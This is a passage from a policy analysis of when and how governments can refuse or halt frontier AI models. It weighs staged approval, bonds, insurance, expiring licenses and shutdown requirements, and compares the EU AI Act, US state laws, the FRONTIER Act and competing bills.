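Officials could also make separate decisions before training, before the company's own staff use the model, before trusted partners get it, and before general release. In the example, an early check lets the regulator refuse at a lower level of harm. Once the developer has spent $1 billion of the $4 billion, finishing costs another $3 billion, while stopping recovers $0.5 billion, so the regulator refuses if the harm exceeds $6.5 billion. Each further billion spent raises that threshold by half a billion, until it reaches $8 billion when all $4 billion is spent.

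Early tests also reduce the loss when a model proves too harmful to approve. Suppose again that the model has a one-in-three chance of causing $13 billion of harm and otherwise causes $4 billion. With reliable tests only at the end, the project's expected net value was about $0.7 billion. If the same tests worked after the first $1 billion of spending, a refusal would lose $0.5 billion instead of $2 billion, and the expected net value would rise to about $1.2 billion.

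Staged approval requires a separate review at each stage, which takes time and expert staff. Approving an early stage can also make it harder to refuse a later one, as Justice Douglas feared with nuclear reactors. Courts are less of a problem, since in *Avco* the California Supreme Court refused to treat approval of preliminary work as a promise to approve the rest.

### Saying in writing that spending earns nothing

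A government can tell developers in advance that spending money does not entitle them to approval. This is easy to do and would help the government in court, because developers usually need an official promise to support a claim. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted such a rule in 2007. It lets a utility do limited work on a reactor site before it has a construction permit, entirely at its own risk. The utility must also file a plan for repairing the site if the NRC refuses the permit.

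The warning doesn't solve the larger problem that refusing a finished asset can be worse for the public than approving it. The company that built the Lake Erie reactor accepted that it was building at its own risk, but Douglas still expected the money it spent to influence the commission.

The same 2007 regulation contains a stronger rule, which forbids the NRC to consider a utility's sunk costs from the limited work when it later decides on the permit. But the regulator in the example already ignores past spending, and she still approves the finished project at a harm of $7 billion. Such a ban would stop only officials who commit the sunk cost fallacy and would approve the project at a harm of $9 billion.

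To remove lock-in altogether, the law would have to tell the regulator to decide as though nobody had built anything yet. She would then refuse at $7 billion and leave the public $1 billion worse off than approval would, which is worthwhile only if the refusal deters other developers. A statute could achieve much the same result by setting a limit on harm and ignoring the developer's finances. Either rule works only if legislators don't make exceptions to it, as Congress did for the Tellico Dam.

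### Bonds and insurance

A bond is money that a developer deposits and loses if it breaks a condition. Suppose a safety measure costs $1.5 billion and would cut the harm from $7 billion to $3 billion. Before building, the developer accepts the measure because it would still make $0.5 billion. After building, it would rather drop the measure, because it knows the regulator would approve anyway. If it had deposited $2 billion, dropping the measure would cost it more than paying for it. The regulator would also be willing to keep the deposit, because doing so transfers money without destroying anything.

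The difficulty with a bond is making sure the money is there. A 1977 federal law requires coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land they mine, but some states let large companies guarantee their own obligations instead. When three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, more than $2 billion of their obligations had no outside backing. An AI bond would have to be cash or a guarantee from someone else, which would be a small burden for Anthropic but could exclude a developer with less money.

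If developers had to carry insurance, a private insurer could also refuse them. The insurer would pay for the harm and has no stake in the data center, so it has no reason to care what the developer has already spent. But insurers price risks from records of past losses, and no such record exists for catastrophic harm from AI. Insurers also would not cover the full risk of nuclear reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act now combines private insurance with a pool that all reactor owners pay into after an accident, and it limits their total liability.

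### Licenses that expire

Under a time-limited license, a developer must reapply after a fixed period, and its permission ends if officials do nothing. The Lake Erie reactor closed this way in 1972. In 1997 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission refused to renew the license of the Edwards Dam, a 160-year-old hydroelectric dam in Maine, and ordered its removal over the owner's objections. The dam supplied only about a tenth of one percent of Maine's electricity, so its customers hardly needed it.

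A one-year license would be a small burden on an AI developer that planned to replace the model by then. But renewal comes when customers depend on the model most, and the pipeline cases suggest that this dependence protects an asset more than the money spent on it does. Letting a license expire would also not recall weights that a company has published.

### Conditions settled before construction

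Officials and a developer can agree on conditions while the design is still open, when they cost less to meet. The monitoring system, for example, cost $1 billion to design in and $4 billion to add later. Some conditions also keep a refusal physically possible. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would do little unless the company had already built a way to shut the model down.

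An early agreement can also protect the developer. In the example, a developer that expects later conditions to cost more than $2 billion will not build. If the government promised to keep their total cost within that limit, it could add conditions after testing without deterring the developer from building. The promise would have to preserve the government's power to refuse, because testing might reveal a danger that cannot be fixed for $2 billion or less.

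### What Europe and the states have enacted

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice before training. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate the total before a large run begins, so notice can arrive before the provider has spent most of the run's cost.

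The European Commission cannot refuse permission to train a model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to order a provider of a general-purpose model to reduce risks, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models already on the market, so the developer will have paid for training by the time the Commission uses them.

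American states have less power. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover disclosure and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a Washington think tank. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. None of these provisions lets a state refuse a model, before or after the money is spent. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had that ban removed. This fits CSIS's finding that the strictest state bills failed, while those closer to industry practice became law.

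California may go further. Recommendations released on November 18 would require independent oversight, allow emergency shutdowns of dangerous models and limit some kinds of development, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, says the recommendations include a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable ones. Unlike a shutdown order, this ban would apply before a developer built the next model. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

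### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is the first federal bill with detailed powers to stop a frontier model. The bill, written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Under Section 4(k), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a fee, but the section gives officials no grounds for rejecting the company's plans. The statement covers only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, not the model or the planned training run. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of the cost of a $1 billion run. The duty also begins up to 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, which requires spending at least $1 billion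 on AI development over three years. Congress could make the form far more useful by adding the planned run and a sentence saying that spending creates no claim to approval.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The test includes neither the model's benefits nor the developer's costs, so it excludes past spending more thoroughly than a simple ban on considering sunk costs would.

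An order would work in steps:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem.
- The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time.
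- A court can review the final order but ordinarily not the provisional one.

One provisional and one final order could last 135 days in total, about three-quarters of the lead of a model that stays competitive for six months. An order would also cover versions the company made by modifying the model's weights, and later models trained largely on its answers. The penalty for defying an order could be $10 million a day, less than half of the roughly $23 million a day it costs to own and run a one-gigawatt site. The bill also makes willful violations a crime, which is probably the greater deterrent.

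Section 8 would allow officials to halt a training run before the developer had paid for all of it, but they would struggle to show that a half-trained model posed an imminent risk. Most orders would therefore come after the money was spent. The bill also reverses the time-limited license, because the government's order expires unless officials renew it and the developer's freedom to release the model has no expiry date.

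Independent verifiers would watch the largest companies, including their internal use of models. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In routine assessments, verifiers would ask whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the example, a model with benefits of $10 billion and harm of $9 billion would pass that test, even though the public would be $1 billion better off if the model were refused and its assets reused. Unlike insurers, verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, though they could lose their licenses.

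Section 8 would also be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future administration might claim that an export order like the one in June rested on other grounds, such as foreign espionage.

The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later step as of September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that no AI bill cleared by a House committee that summer had reached the floor. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Trahan has since written a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

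Hashim and colleagues compare that revision with two newer bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it would apply after training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let federal officials require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Those limits would apply before a company spent money on the next model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but its emergency powers would begin almost at once.

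The companies themselves prefer narrower rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would therefore have to persuade a judge first, as merger regulators do, while the FRONTIER Act would let them act first and defend the order afterwards. Both would mostly take effect after developers had spent the money.

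| Law or proposal | Strongest power over a model | Before or after the developer pays for the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Restrict or withdraw it from the market | Notice can come before training, the power comes after |
| California and New York laws | Require disclosure and incident reports | After, with no power to refuse |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Suspend training, internal use or release in an emergency | Usually after |
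| MONITOR Act | Refuse release | After |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Limit growth in abilities, block dangerous models | Limits before, blocking after |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a court to block it | After |

Other proposals also apply between training and release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would place a duty of care on AI companies. A 2025 bill would forbid release unless the developer took part in federal testing, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that sum would hurt even the largest companies. But it is less than a twentieth of the daily cost of a one-gigawatt site, so a company might well pay it to keep a successful model on sale, unless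 courts imposed much more than the minimum.

### How much can officials know before training?

Nearly every measure in the table applies only once a model exists. Collingridge's dilemma is a good reason for this, since officials know least about a technology when it is easiest to change. Before a training run, a regulator has the developer's plan, the amount of computing and the test results of earlier models, but she cannot test the model itself. A final decision at that point would rule out the uncertain project described above, which is worth building if she can wait for good tests.

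The amount of computing used to train a model is also an imperfect sign of danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today with about an eighth as many two years later, and fall below the threshold. Developers also improve a model after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. They reward successful answers through reinforcement learning, connect the model to software tools, and let it work longer on each question.

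The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem, because its threshold counts the computing a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold does not count gains from better tools or the computing a model uses while answering. The bill requires officials to consider advances in efficiency when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

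A threshold can still be useful if it only determines who must give notice. Officials can then use tests to decide which models need restrictions, which is the approach the June executive order takes for cyberattack abilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its abilities or number of users.

Officials can make an early decision without predicting what a model will be able to do. They can judge from the plan whether the developer can protect the weights from thieves, will pause for tests at set points, and can shut the model down. A permit could also require the developer to write down the abilities it expects and stop for a review if the model exceeds them.

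Collingridge wanted governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, rather than decide everything early. He distrusted projects with long construction times, heavy capital costs and special infrastructure. A frontier data center has all three features, but its chips can switch to another model within a day, so stopping one training run is much easier to correct than stopping a half-built reactor. These replies make a good case for early conditions and a chance to stop midway, but a weaker one for a final refusal before training, unless officials already know from earlier models that the next one would be too dangerous to build.

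### Foreign rivals and harmless models

A rule on training is easier to escape than a rule on sales. An American company might train abroad, and a foreign developer not covered by the rule could build a model that American companies are forbidden to build. Moving a frontier training run is difficult because it needs a site with many thousands of chips and enough power to run them. American export controls also give officials some influence over where advanced chips go. A law could cover American companies wherever they train, and apply release rules to every company that sells to Americans. Neither step would stop a foreign company from publishing its model's weights.

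This objection would apply most strongly to the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, because they could slow American developers before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. Notice requirements, security rules and tests at set points would reduce any lead over foreign rivals far less. Effectively refusing a whole class of models, whether early or late, probably requires agreement among the few countries that can train them.

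Review would also impose costs on harmless models. Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion over six months, and a one-month review eliminates a sixth of that, or about $1.7 billion. If a dangerous model would cause $13 billion of harm, refusing it after construction saves the public $5 billion. A review that never makes a mistake is then worthwhile if at least one model in four is dangerous. If the harm would be $100 billion, one in 56 is enough. Disagreements about delay therefore depend mostly on how much harm people expect in the worst case.

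The delay would be shorter if officials tested early versions while training continued. Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when a review runs late. If a missed deadline let the developer go ahead, it could gain by answering questions slowly. Pausing the deadline until the developer supplies the information, as the merger law does, would remove that advantage without letting officials delay a harmless model indefinitely.
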